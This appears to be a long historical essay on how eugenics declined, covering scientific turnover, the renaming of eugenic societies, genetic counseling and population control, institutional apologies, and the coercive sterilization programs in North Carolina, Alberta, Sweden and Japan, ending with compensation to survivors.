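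Some evidence does suggest that younger scientists take up new ideas more readily. The EduLedger's *Less established researchers more prone to try out new ideas* describes work by Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen, who identified when new terms first appeared in biomedical papers and how long the people using them had been publishing. Early-career researchers were more likely, on average, to try out newer ideas in their papers. This is compatible with the other findings, because older scientists may be slower to build a project on a new idea but just as willing to accept that it is right.

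None of these cases closely resembles eugenics. A geologist who accepted plate tectonics had to give up a belief about the Earth, but a eugenicist could accept that feeblemindedness had many causes and still want to control who had children, as Fisher did.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

The best test of Planck's second claim is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for achievements such as large grants, heavily cited papers or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

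The economists then defined the field that each star had left behind. The head of a life sciences laboratory usually appears last in a paper's list of authors, so they took every paper on which the star had been last author in the five years before death and ran it through a government search program that finds similar papers. The program compares subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, and does not use citations or collaborations. They counted each resulting cluster as one subfield. There were 3,076 subfields, with an average of about 76 papers each by the time of the star's death.

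Subfields grow and fade even when no star dies, so the economists needed a comparison. They matched each dead star's papers with papers by living stars of about the same age that appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. This gave them 31,142 control subfields. They then compared the change in papers per year after a death with the change in the matched subfields over the same period. They excluded the star's own papers so that losing them could not affect the result.

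Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The total rose by about 5.2 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of half a percent to a rise of 11 percent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers to begin with, so their decline lowered the total by about 2 percent, while the increase among everyone else raised it by nearly 8 percent.

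Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the star's work. Their papers were also good, at least as measured by citations. The number of papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent rose by 38 percent, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review federal grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Entry was also weaker where the star's collaborators held positions of influence, although many of those differences were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

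### Applying the findings to eugenics

Penrose resembles these newcomers. He took up the central question of mainline eugenics, the causes of mental defect, and applied clinical methods from medicine. But he did not wait for the field's leaders to die or retire. He began the Colchester survey while Pearson still held the Galton chair and published it while Fisher did. Morgan, Jennings and Boas had not waited for Davenport to retire either. The stars in the modern study may have deterred outsiders by their presence, but by the late 1920s Davenport was no longer eminent enough to do that.

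The founders also left at ages for which the study gives little basis for prediction. The effect came mainly from stars who died young, and was small and uncertain for older ones. Three quarters of the 452 stars had died by the age of 67, whereas Davenport retired at 68, Grant died at 71, Pearson retired at 76 and Osborn died at 78.

A more basic difficulty is that Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants in ordinary biomedical research, where nobody was trying to end the field. The newcomers seldom overturned the assumptions they found there. A rise in outsiders' papers can mean that a subfield has better ideas, but it doesn't show whether those ideas served a good or harmful purpose. They also leave open whether their results hold for industrial research or for fields that depend on expensive shared equipment. Eugenics, a movement with its own societies, patrons and statutes, differs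 even more from what they studied.

Other evidence from inside eugenics suggests that generational turnover did not play a large role in changing what people believed. Provine found that geneticists' attitudes to race differences were unchanged in 1939, after most of the founders' careers had ended. Most signers of the 1939 manifesto were a generation younger than Davenport, but they kept the eugenic aim. Age also did not predict the replies to UNESCO's second statement on race, which William Castle approved in his eighties and C. D. Darlington opposed in his forties.

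Turnover did affect posts and money, as it had at the Record Office, and nobody of comparable standing took up Davenport's family charts after him. It also gave critics a chance at influential posts. Fisher's move to Cambridge in 1943 left the Galton chair at University College London vacant. He disapproved of Penrose as his successor, but Haldane, by then a professor at the college, wanted Penrose, who took over in 1945.

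A vacancy made change possible, but the successor decided what would change. In London, the first successor prolonged academic eugenics and the second helped to end it. Most of the younger people who took over the societies wanted to reform eugenics and, eventually, rename it. The sterilization laws depended even less on the founders' lifespans, because legislators and hospital boards controlled them. The last of the five founders died in 1944, but Oregon did not repeal its law until 1983.

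## How the research continued under other names

By 1961 Lionel Penrose had been a professor of eugenics for sixteen years, though he rejected its aim. That year he complained to University College London that the "stigma of eugenics" handicapped research in human genetics and asked the college to rename his chair. *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) opens with this complaint, then describes how other scientists coped with a word that had become embarrassing.

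A research program has a name, a set of claims, an aim and a means of pursuing it, and its members can give up one of these and keep the rest. Penrose had inherited the name of eugenics but rejected its aim, while some of his contemporaries kept the aim and changed almost everything else, one part at a time.

### Osborn and Blacker

Frederick Osborn, a wealthy, self-taught student of population and a nephew of Henry Fairfield Osborn, led the reform of the American Eugenics Society from the late 1930s. In 1937 he advised eugenicists to admit their past failures and to stop calling themselves scientists, because the claim antagonized specialists. When a critic suggested in 1943 that eugenics was in decline, he replied that he welcomed the decline of any eugenics that preached "the genetic superiority of certain social classes". In a 1954 letter to the physician Nash Herndon, he wrote that Nazi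 excesses no more deserved to be called eugenics than the Soviet system deserved to be called democracy. Herndon had performed involuntary sterilizations for North Carolina's eugenics program, according to the American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History* (2023).

Osborn thought the future of eugenics lay with demography, the statistical study of populations. Surveys showed that less successful couples wanted contraception. If they got it, they would have fewer children, and the gap in birth rates between rich and poor would narrow. Osborn argued in 1956 that eugenicists could pursue their goals this way without raising the "eugenic question." But the plan would improve heredity only if successful people had better genes on average, and Ramsden notes that eugenicists went on assuming that they did. Osborn had publicly renounced the idea that whole classes were superior, but his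 plan still depended on a weaker version of it.

In Britain the reformer was C. P. Blacker, a psychiatrist who became general secretary of the Eugenics Society in 1931. That year he took up the case of a man, recorded as H, who wanted to be sterilized. A surgeon at Guy's Hospital in London refused because he doubted that the operation was legal in a public hospital. Blacker found a private surgeon in Leicester, and members of the society's council paid the bill. Blacker then told readers of *The Eugenics Review* about the "very satisfactory results". Preventing one or two births could not change the nation's heredity, but a grateful volunteer was good publicity for a campaign to legalize voluntary sterilization. Aylward and McGuire conclude that the society's effort was calculated.

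*Christianity and Eugenics* (Baker, 2014) shows that the society had always softened its message for the public, even before reformers like Blacker. When it published a collection of Galton's essays in 1909, it left out his attack on the power of prayer, and it restored the missing chapters only in 1951. In 1911 its leaders agreed to do "as much unobtrusive work as possible" on venereal disease and to keep the subject out of their journal. Milder language from a eugenics society is therefore weak evidence that its members had changed their minds.

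Ronald Fisher thought the reformers had changed too much. But Time's *Improving the Breed* reported that in the mid-1950s the society's 500 members still openly hoped that people they considered superior would have larger families and people they considered inferior would have smaller ones. By 1960 Blacker had persuaded the society's council to work by less obvious means, a policy he called "crypto-eugenics".

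### The new names

The societies and journals changed their names over a period of 35 years.

| Old name | New name | Year |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Eugenics* | *Annals of Human Genetics* | 1954 |
| *Eugenical News* | *Eugenics Quarterly* | 1954 |
| *Eugenics Quarterly* | *Social Biology* | 1969 |
| American Eugenics Society | Society for the Study of Social Biology | 1972 |
| Eugenics Society (Britain) | Galton Institute | 1989 |

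In 1954, Lionel Penrose renamed his laboratory's journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*, the *Annals of Human Genetics*. The American Eugenics Society launched *Eugenics Quarterly* the same year. Britain's Eugenics Society became the Galton Institute in 1989 and the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021.

According to *American Eugenics Society (1926-1972)*, the society stated that its new name reflected no change in its interests or policy. The statement is plausible because the larger changes had come earlier, though the society's leaders may have been reassuring old supporters. In 1930 the society had 1,260 members, most of them rich and few of them scientists. By 1960 it had fewer than 400, most of them scientists or physicians. Osborn (1968) still subtitled *The future of human heredity* "an introduction to eugenics in modern society" a year before the journal dropped the word.

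Human geneticists founded the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948, partly to restore the field's credibility, but nine of its presidents also served as directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society before 1972. Three of them held posts in both societies at the same time. In December 1953, James Neel, who became president of the genetics society the next year, declined Osborn's invitation to join the eugenics society. He wrote that he did "not question the objectives of the Society" but doubted that the time had come to carry them out. He also disliked what the word "eugenics" had come to suggest.

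### Genetic counseling

Heredity clinics, which grew into modern genetic counseling, are one way to judge how much the work had changed. A counselor tells a couple how likely they are to have a child with an inherited disease, and the couple decides what to do. If both carry the same recessive condition, for example, the chance is one in four. Counselors mostly dealt with specific diseases whose inheritance doctors understood, so their evidence was far better than the Record Office's.

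The purpose of genetic counseling changed more slowly. Robert Resta, a retired genetic counselor, and the historian Diane Paul point out that until the 1980s most studies of whether counseling worked measured its effect on the number of disabled people or on clients' decisions (Resta and Paul (2023), in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*). Suppose a couple understands the one-in-four risk and has another child anyway. If counseling exists to help people decide, it has succeeded, but researchers using those measures would have counted it as a failure. Their measures belong to a program for improving the population, even when nobody coerces the couple.

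Neel criticized counselors who steered their clients, but Franz Kallmann, president of the genetics society in 1952, had advocated compulsory sterilization of people with schizophrenia and their relatives, including relatives without symptoms.

Sickle cell screening showed that genetic testing could serve old prejudices. In 1972 Congress funded screening for the disease, which is recessive. Several American states then passed laws that treated Black people as the only group at risk, and the states used tests that could not tell carriers from patients. The laws did not guarantee confidentiality or counseling, and carriers lost jobs and insurance. James Bowman, who directed a sickle cell center at the University of Chicago, warned that such laws could revive the "misadventures and racism of eugenics movements". Linus Pauling, the chemist who had traced the disease to a change in hemoglobin,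 had proposed tattooing carriers' foreheads and restricting whom they could marry. Like Harry Laughlin's model law, his proposal would have punished healthy people for the genes they carried.

### Population control

Osborn's other project was population control, the effort to slow world population growth by lowering birth rates, mainly in poor countries. He was vice-president of the Population Council, the leading American organization in the field, from 1952 to 1957, then its president for two years. He got some money there for fellowships and conferences in medical genetics, but only by accepting that the council cared more about the number of people than their heredity.

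Science for the People's *The Work of Raymond Pearl* argues that eugenics became population control between 1920 and 1940 but was still, at its core, a wealthy class controlling the childbearing of the poor. This describes Osborn's reasoning fairly well, and it also fits Hermann Muller, who wrote in 1957 that people who had accepted limits on numbers would find it "a short and logical step" to consider the quality of their children's genes.

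It fits the demographers less well. Kingsley Davis, one of the most influential, left "quality" out of a 1945 volume on world population partly because he thought scientists knew little about it beyond specific disorders. A demographer could want fewer births in poor countries without believing that poor people have worse genes. That difference matters when deciding whether the science was the same, though it would have mattered less to a woman under pressure to accept sterilization.

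### Eugenics in the open

Some scientists kept the old name. In his 1949 presidential address to the American Society of Human Genetics, Muller argued that harmful mutations were accumulating. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes some when their carriers die early or have no children. If medicine keeps more carriers alive and radiation causes more mutations, the total rises until selection again removes mutations as fast as they arise. Muller wanted the 3 percent of people with the most harmful mutations to choose not to have children. He later also proposed "germinal choice", in which couples would volunteer to use sperm from men of outstanding ability.

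The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky thought Muller was wrong to assume that one set of genes was best. People who carry one copy of the sickle cell variant resist malaria, so removing the variant from a malarial region would do harm as well as good. More generally, a varied population can adapt when conditions change. Dobzhansky still did not reject eugenics. In *Mankind Evolving* (1962) he accepted segregation or sterilization for people with serious hereditary defects who could not decide for themselves, and he wrote a friendly preface to Osborn's book.

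In 1962 the Ciba Foundation, a scientific charity, held a meeting in London where Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wondered aloud whether a government could add a contraceptive to food and give the antidote only to people licensed to have children. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes nearly all the delegates as supporters of some form of non-racial eugenics. Marc Klein, a French endocrinologist who had survived Auschwitz and seen the sterilization experiments there, warned them that their policies would entrench social inequality, but nobody answered him. Reviewers in leading journals praised the published proceedings, and such ideas remained acceptable in most countries until the 1980s.

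### Continuity or break?

Historians interpret this record differently. Daniel Kevles, whose *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985) is the standard history, took Penrose's complaint as evidence that eugenics had become "virtually a dirty word" after the Holocaust. But he also traced the reform eugenicists' move into postwar genetics, so his point was more about the word falling out of favor than about the aim ending. Nathaniel Comfort's *The Science of Human Perfection* (2012) emphasizes continuity, connecting eugenics to modern medicine's interest in improving people as well as curing them. Alexandra Minna Stern's history of genetic counseling, *Telling Genes* (2012), gives as much weight to the breaks as to the continuities.

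Resta and Paul think much of the dispute is about definitions. If eugenics means state control of reproduction, a good deal of it ended when governments stopped compelling people. If it also includes private choices shaped by social ideas about health and intelligence, it continued in counseling, population control and the argument that prenatal testing saves public money. They do not claim that the broader definition is correct. Some bioethicists accept the word and defend a "liberal eugenics" that leaves decisions to parents, and Anomaly contrasts this with the older kind.

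A definition of eugenics that requires compulsion would exclude the British society's 1931 push for a voluntary law, one of the movement's main prewar campaigns. A broader definition can include a couple who have no interest in the population and only want to spare a child a fatal disease. Besides whether people have a choice, it matters who sets the goal and what counts as success. By that standard, genetic counseling broke with eugenics when its practitioners stopped judging it by the number of disabled births, well after the word "eugenics" had fallen out of favor.

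Nor did everything move under new names. The Pioneer Fund went on paying for the older kind of research on race.

### The apologies

The Carnegie Institution was among the first major American scientific bodies to apologize, on 12 August 2020. Isaacs admitted that until then it had dealt with its past by "attempting to distance ourselves" from it. The American Museum of Natural History, which had hosted the second eugenics congress a hundred years earlier, followed in September 2021 with its *Museum Statement on Eugenics* (2021). The journal *Science* and its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, acknowledged that year that they had played a "shameful and notable role" in making eugenics acceptable to scientists, as quoted in BioEdge's *‘Science’ apologises for complicity in spreading the philosophy of eugenics* (2021).

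The American Society of Human Genetics apologized on 24 January 2023, nearly 75 years after its founding, for its early leaders' part in eugenics and for its silence when others used genetics to support racism. In 1969, for example, its committee on social issues had declined to rebut Arthur Jensen because its members "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". The society also stopped naming its awards after individuals until it had reviewed their pasts, according to its *Member Letter* (2023). Its 1999 statement condemning coercive eugenics had concerned what governments might do.

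Public events explain better than new evidence why the apologies came so close together. Resta and Paul note that historians had documented the genetics society's ties to eugenics for more than 30 years, in readable books available in any library. *Race science without racists* recounts that *Nature* apologized for its record on race after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and a racist massacre in Buffalo in 2022. The centenary of the 1921 congress prompted events that Turda (2022), in *Legacies of eugenics*, calls unprecedented in their global reach. In February 2021, Britain's Genetics Society asked for a history of its involvement in eugenics, which the historians published in April 2026.

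An apology can also simplify the past. Resta and Paul criticize the genetics society for repeating the claim that public support for eugenics collapsed once people learned of Nazi crimes. They also criticize it for presenting Muller, its first president, only as a critic of the movement. In the 1932 speech that the society quoted to show his opposition, Muller also said that the sterilization of "imbeciles" was "of course unquestionable".

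## How sterilization outlived the science

Hospital superintendents whose authority came from a statute could keep sterilizing patients after scientists disowned Davenport's pedigrees and foundations stopped paying for them. Of the four endings, the end of practices and laws usually came last. Japan began its program only after American specialists had dismissed much of the science behind it.

The most useful starting date for measuring the lag is 1936, when the American Neurological Association's committee published its report on sterilization. The committee rejected much of the research and wanted legislators to remove epilepsy from the sterilization laws, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. Counting from David Heron's 1913 pamphlet would add 23 years to every lag in the table.

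### Five programs compared

| Program | Law in force from | Last operations | Law repealed | Operations | Share after 1945 | Years from 1936 to last operations | Years from 1936 to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 | 1981 | 2003 or later | over 60,000 | about 30% (estimate) | 45 | 67 or more |
| North Carolina | 1929 | 1974 | 2003 | about 7,600 | about 75% | 38 | 67 |
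| Alberta | 1928 | 1972 | 1972 | 2,834 | 60–65% (estimate) | 36 | 36 |
| Sweden | 1935 | 1975 | 1975 | 62,888 | at least 75% | 39 | 39 |
| Japan | 1948 | 1996 | 1996 | 24,993 | all | 60 | 60 |

The American totals come from the North Carolina Governor's Task Force's *Final Report to the Governor of the State of North Carolina* (2012). They leave out an unknown number of operations that doctors and hospitals performed without asking any state board. Oregon carried out the last operation under an American eugenics law in 1981, but North Carolina kept its involuntary sterilization law until 2003.

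The Alberta figures come from *Sterilizing the “Feeble-minded”* (Grekul, Krahn and Odynak, 2004), which reconstructs the record from the provincial board's files and minutes. The paper also gives yearly sterilization rates per 100,000 residents for several American states and the whole country. Multiplying the national rates by the American population gives roughly 1,200 operations in 1947, 1,500 in 1950 and 500 in 1963, which suggests a total of about 19,000 after 1945. The Alberta estimate uses the same method.

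The Swedish share is a minimum. The official count, in 1997 års steriliseringsutredning's *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935–1975*, includes 1,916 operations before 1940. BioEdge (2025), quoting the *Washington Post*, gives 800 operations in 1941 and about 2,000 a year from the late 1940s. Even if Swedish doctors had performed 2,000 a year from 1940 to 1945, the total by the end of the war would have been only about 14,000.

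These totals do not all count the same thing. The Swedish Government's *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975 och regeringens åtgärder* (2001), a report to parliament, estimates that about half of the Swedish patients had requested the operation. Doctors sterilized about 9 percent without consent. Another 24 percent agreed under conditions close to compulsion, for example because an institution would not otherwise discharge them. The files contain signs of persuasion or pressure in a further 10 percent of cases. The fairest comparison with Alberta's 2,834 is therefore the roughly 21,000 Swedish patients who did not consent or who agreed under near-compulsion. Most of the coercion came early, so the share of coerced operations after 1945 must be lower than the table's 75 percent.

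In August 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *Sterilization Effort in Sweden for Racial Purposes Is Revealed* reported that Sweden had sterilized 60,000 women to remove "inferior" racial types. The inquiry that followed found no clear sign of ethnic targeting, except against people labeled *tattare*, a derogatory word for Sweden's Travellers. In 22 of 2,088 sampled files, officials seemed to have sought sterilization because of that label. At that rate, the total would be between 600 and 700 people.

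Japan sterilized patients as young as nine. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *旧優生保護法に係るこれまでの経緯*, a history of the Eugenic Protection Law, counts about 16,500 operations that did not require the patient's consent and about 8,500 that did. Consent may have meant little in some of the second group. According to BioEdge's *Details of Japan’s experiment with eugenic sterilization released* (2026), health officials told local authorities that they could tolerate deception when a patient had a hereditary disease.

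In the United States, too, a law could stay in force while doctors stopped using it. The national rate fell from 2.05 operations per 100,000 people a year in the 1930s to 0.81 in 1947 and 0.26 in 1963. In California, the most active state in the late 1930s, the rate fell from about 15 to 2 by the early 1950s. A wartime shortage of surgeons probably explains some of the drop, but neither rate recovered. In the 1970s, 26 states still had sterilization laws, which most of them hardly used. North Carolina's rate rose from 2.50 in the 1930s to 6.65 from 1948 to 1955.

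### North Carolina's Eugenics Board

North Carolina passed a eugenics law in 1919, but there is no record that anyone used it. The state sterilized 49 people under a 1929 law before its supreme court struck that law down in 1933 because it gave patients no notice of a hearing and no right to appeal. Legislators promptly fixed both defects and created a five-member Eugenics Board to receive petitions, notify patients and hear their cases. The court had objected only to the procedure, so these changes were enough to satisfy it. The state sterilized about 150 times as many people under the new law as under the 1929 law.

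The new law had no expiry date, so it would stay in force unless opponents persuaded a majority to repeal it. Members sat on the board because of the posts they held, which included attorney general and head of the state welfare department. When one left office, the successor joined the board, so it could not dwindle as the eugenics societies did.

At first the board dealt mostly with people in state institutions. A 1937 law let state hospitals admit people temporarily just to sterilize them, which opened the program to people living at home. County welfare officials could also petition the board about families they supervised, which few other states allowed. The welfare offices had many people to propose for sterilization by the time the state's mental hospitals had fewer new patients to put forward.

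The Human Betterment League, a private group founded in Winston-Salem in 1947 with money from a hosiery manufacturer and an heir to the Procter & Gamble fortune, also lobbied for the program and mailed pamphlets across the state. In one pamphlet, the League noted that nobody would let a "moron" drive a train and asked why society trusted such people to raise children. This argument did not depend on mental defect being hereditary.

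The number of operations in North Carolina rose from 1,606 in the 1940s to 2,983 in the 1950s, counting each decade from July. The Los Angeles Times' *Forced sterilization worth $50,000, North Carolina panel says* (2012) notes that this rise came despite unfavorable comparisons with Nazi eugenics. Two in five of all patients were under 20, and some were as young as ten. About 85 percent were female, and Kaelber's *Eugenics/Sexual Sterilizations in North Carolina* puts the share at 99 percent by the late 1960s. Forty percent of all patients were not white, compared with about a quarter of the state's population.

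In 1968 the board approved the sterilization of Elaine Riddick, a Black fourteen-year-old who had become pregnant when a neighbor raped her. Her grandmother, who could not read, signed the consent form with an X. Doctors sterilized Riddick just after she gave birth, and she learned of it only years later, when she was married and trying to have another child. Like Carrie Buck forty years earlier, she had become a candidate for sterilization because a man had raped her. By 1968, though, hardly any geneticist would have defended the diagnosis the state relied on.

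### What kept the operations going

Alberta's board had the same basic design as North Carolina's. In 43 years it considered 4,785 cases, approved 99 percent and deferred the rest. Grekul and colleagues found that it never refused one. It dealt with about 13 cases at each meeting and spent at most 13 minutes on each case. John MacEachran, a philosopher at the University of Alberta, chaired it from 1929 to 1965. Only 19 people besides him and his successor ever served on it. The board gave its members no reason to question their earlier decisions, though a board like this can look like a safeguard to outsiders.

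The only real obstacle was the patient's consent. The original law required it unless the patient was mentally incapable, in which case a relative had to agree. Many refused, so in 1937 the government removed the requirement for anyone a doctor called "mentally defective". Surgeons eventually sterilized 89 percent of the people the board approved when it required no consent, and 15 percent when the patient alone had to consent. Most of the first group were children and teenagers in training schools, and most of the second were adults in mental hospitals, but the gap is so large that consent must explain much of it.

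Officials could also press relatives to give in. In 1950 a father objected to his son's operation, and the board told the institution's superintendent to persuade him. If the father insisted on taking the boy home unsterilized, the superintendent was to make him understand that he would be responsible for any trouble that followed. Surgeons sterilized the son four months later.

How often the law was used depended heavily on the doctors running each institution. The mental hospital at Ponoka presented about 8 percent of its patients for sterilization each year in the 1930s but only 1 percent in the 1960s. The Provincial Training School for children and young people in Red Deer, under the same law and the same board, kept presenting about 5 percent of its residents a year for four decades. In 1951 the school's superintendent proposed presenting younger children, and the board told him to wait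 until they reached adolescence.

Swedish institutions varied in the same way. Some doctors routinely applied to sterilize their patients while others almost never did, according to *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000), an account of the official inquiry in the Swedish medical journal *Läkartidningen*. In one case from 1940, the matron of a care home applied to have a 20-year-old resident sterilized. The examining doctor noted that the woman thought quickly and had good judgment. She told him she found the operation a little degrading, because she had thought it was only for people who were "a bit backward". He firmly recommended it anyway. In 1947 the national medical board advised doctors that they did not have to drop an application if a husband or father objected.

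Institutions also had a practical reason to sterilize. Alberta's 1928 law let the board approve surgery if a patient "might safely be discharged" once there was no risk of children. An operation could free a bed that the patient might otherwise have occupied for decades, so a superintendent with a waiting list could see the benefit whatever they believed about genes. This also gave staff leverage over patients who wanted to go home, since they could agree to the surgery or stay.

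The biggest change was in the justification for sterilization. In 1935 several Alberta doctors defended it partly by arguing that the children of parents they considered defective would be "double handicapped by both heritage and early environment". The argument about environment would have remained even if critics had proved that heredity played no part. In 1937 the province added the risk of "mental injury" to a patient's children as a ground for surgery, which brought in people it considered "incapable of intelligent parenthood". The gap between the proportions of women and men that institutions put forward for sterilization then widened, probably because officials blamed bad parenting mainly on mothers.

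In Sweden the official reasons shifted in a similar way. Among the women whose files 1997 års steriliseringsutredning sampled, doctors gave purely medical reasons for 41 percent between 1941 and 1952 and 91 percent between 1964 and 1975. "Medical" reasons often meant exhaustion from having many children in bad conditions, and by the later period most of the women wanted the operation. A change in justification can therefore accompany a real improvement, as in Sweden, or keep a compulsory program going, as in Alberta, depending on whether patients can refuse.

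Japan's sterilization law covered more than hereditary conditions from early on. One section let boards approve surgery for people with non-hereditary mental illness or disability if a guardian agreed, and doctors performed 1,909 operations under it. They sterilized another 1,551 people because of leprosy, an infectious disease. These two groups make up about 14 percent of the Japanese total. Even if every claim about heredity were true, the eugenic argument would not apply to them. Legislators passed the law unanimously in 1948, amid concern about overpopulation and illegal abortions, and its eugenic aims included preventing the birth of "inferior" descendants.

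### What the courts stopped

The United States Supreme Court first ruled against a sterilization law in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma could sterilize people with three convictions for serious crimes "involving moral turpitude". Jack Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The law exempted embezzlers, so the state could sterilize a repeat chicken thief but not a clerk who repeatedly stole from an employer.

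The justices ruled unanimously for Skinner. William O. Douglas wrote that the case involved "one of the basic civil rights of man", and that there was no reason to think a tendency to larceny was hereditary but a tendency to embezzlement was not. Chief Justice Harlan Stone came closest to asking whether the science was sound. He agreed with the result, but on the ground that the state had never given Skinner a chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not inheritable.

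But Skinner won because Oklahoma had treated similar criminals unequally. Douglas distinguished the case from *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision upholding Virginia's sterilization law, and left that decision standing. The Skinner ruling made it hard to sterilize people as a punishment but did not protect patients in institutions or families on welfare. North Carolina performed at least three quarters of its sterilizations after the ruling.

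The Relf case exposed a system of sterilization that operated without eugenics boards. In June 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, Black sisters aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had put an X on a form that she believed was for contraceptive injections. The family sued, and in March 1974 the federal judge Gerhard Gesell found that federally funded programs were sterilizing an estimated 100,000 to 150,000 poor people a year, and that officials had pressured an unknown number of them into the operation by threatening to take away their welfare benefits.

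Gesell barred the use of federal money to sterilize minors and adults who were legally unable to consent. Stricter federal rules followed. Since 1979 they have required patients to be at least 21 and to wait 30 days after signing a consent form, but they cover only operations that the federal government pays for. Gesell's estimate was higher than the number of sterilizations the eugenics boards had ever approved, and none of the patients he counted had a hearing. Most of them had probably wanted the surgery, so his estimate is not a count of abuses.

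In North Carolina, eugenic sterilization declined before Relf, the case often credited with ending it. Grekul and colleagues report that the state sterilized only five people in 1972. The federal government had started paying for sterilizations of poor patients in 1971, so a welfare official who wanted a client sterilized no longer needed the state eugenics board. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a shift of sterilizations to clinics with fewer formal checks. Better contraception and the civil rights movement also made the old procedure harder to defend, and the available figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

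### Voters, officials and patients

Alberta repealed its sterilization law in 1972, soon after an election brought in a new Conservative government. The Social Credit party had governed since 1935, and its leaders relied heavily on experts and faced little criticism from the press. To explain why the program lasted, Grekul and colleagues also point to the Catholic Church's weakness in the province and an oil boom that left voters with little reason to complain. No new scientific finding prompted the repeal, and the eugenics board approved its last cases under doctors who still believed in the work.

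In 1947 Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against officials, strongly criticized institutions for making sterilization a condition of discharge. He thought this broke the law's requirement of consent. Parliament and the government did nothing visible in response, but sterilizations in institutions fell sharply in the early 1950s, and the official inquiry thought his criticism might have contributed. The Swedish Government treats the 1950s, rather than the end of the war, as the turning point from compulsion to choice. Some compulsion lasted until a new law, in force from 1976, allowed sterilization only at the patient's own request. Operations then rose to about 8,000 a year because people wanted them.

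Japan removed the eugenic provisions from its Eugenic Protection Law in 1996, when the government was paying more attention to the rights of disabled people. Geneticists had been able to criticize the law for nearly half a century, but the ministry's history attributes the change to the effort to end discrimination.

Journalists usually reported on the programs after the operations had stopped. Maciej Zaremba published his articles on Sweden in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in 1997, 21 years after the new law took effect. Swedish historians had described the program in a 1991 book without causing a comparable scandal. The *Winston-Salem Journal* ran its series on North Carolina in 2002, 28 years after the state's last operation. The governor apologized, and the following year the legislature repealed what was left of the law. In both places the reporting mainly changed how governments treated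 the survivors.

### After the eugenics boards

The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*. Later decisions on contraception and bodily autonomy make the justices unlikely to uphold Virginia's law today, but lower courts can still cite the case. In 2001 a federal appeals court did so in the case of a Missouri woman with a mild intellectual disability, who had agreed to sterilization after social workers told her it would improve her chances of getting her children back. The judges ruled that officials had violated her rights by giving her no hearing, but wrote that involuntary sterilization is not always unconstitutional. Many states still let a judge authorize the operation for a disabled adult under guardianship. When North Carolina closed its board in 1977, it transferred this power to the courts.

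Sterilization without proper consent also returned in California's prisons, which had no eugenics program. Between 2006 and 2010, doctors working for the prison system sterilized nearly 150 women without the approvals that state rules required, as the Center for Investigative Reporting reported in 2013. The gynecologist at one prison defended the cost by comparing it with what the state would save in welfare payments for unwanted children. The state auditor later examined 144 operations over a slightly longer period and found defects in the consent process for 39.

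No law authorized these operations, and many of the women may have agreed to them, so they were not a continuation of the old program. But the argument about welfare costs was the same one that had outlasted the genetic argument in North Carolina. A woman in prison also depends on its doctors and guards much as Carrie Buck depended on the Virginia colony. This time journalists helped stop the practice. California banned sterilization for birth control in its prisons in 2014, and in 2021 it set up a compensation fund for survivors of both the prison operations and the old state program.

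### Redress

Leilani Muir won the first large award. Alberta had sterilized her at 14 after a single intelligence test, telling her that surgeons were removing her appendix. In 1996 a court awarded her nearly one million Canadian dollars in damages and costs. Hundreds of others then sued. In 1998 the provincial government tried to limit their claims by invoking a clause of the Canadian constitution that lets legislatures override certain rights, but backed down after a public outcry. It settled the remaining cases the next year. The provincial archive had destroyed four fifths of the board's case files in 1988, reportedly to save space.

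Sweden used a fixed payment to avoid long trials. From 1999, survivors could claim 175,000 kronor if, for example, they had been minors, had lived in an institution or had never signed a consent form. The government had expected 500 to 1,000 successful claims, but the final number was almost 1,600, according to Eugenics Archive. That is about 8 percent of the 21,000 people Swedish doctors had sterilized without consent or under conditions close to compulsion. Only living people could claim, and many had died before Zaremba's articles appeared.

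North Carolina took longer to pay. After the governor apologized in 2002, a commission made recommendations that nobody acted on. A state House committee proposed $20,000 per survivor in 2008, but the legislature did not fund it. The Governor's Task Force recommended $50,000 in 2012, estimating that 1,500 to 2,000 victims were still alive. In 2013 the legislature set aside $10 million to divide among those who qualified, and about 220 people did. The rules covered only operations that the Eugenics Board had approved, so they excluded people whose doctors or county officials had never asked the board.

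Japan's government resisted for longer than the others but has since gone further. The first victim sued in Sendai in January 2018, and in 2019 parliament offered each survivor 3.2 million yen. The government argued in court that the claims were too old. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this defense in a case that, according to ABC News' *Japan's top court orders government to compensate disabled people*, covered about a dozen victims. The judges ruled that the sterilization provisions had been unconstitutional and that the state would be abusing its rights if it used the passage of time to escape liability.

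Parliament passed a new compensation law unanimously that October. Since January 2025 it has offered 15 million yen (about $100,000) to each person sterilized under the old law and 5 million yen to a spouse. Unlike the Swedish and North Carolina schemes, it lets relatives claim on behalf of victims who have died. Survivors also receive the earlier 3.2 million yen, and people who had abortions under the old law's eugenic provisions can claim 2 million yen. Doctors performed about 59,000 such abortions.

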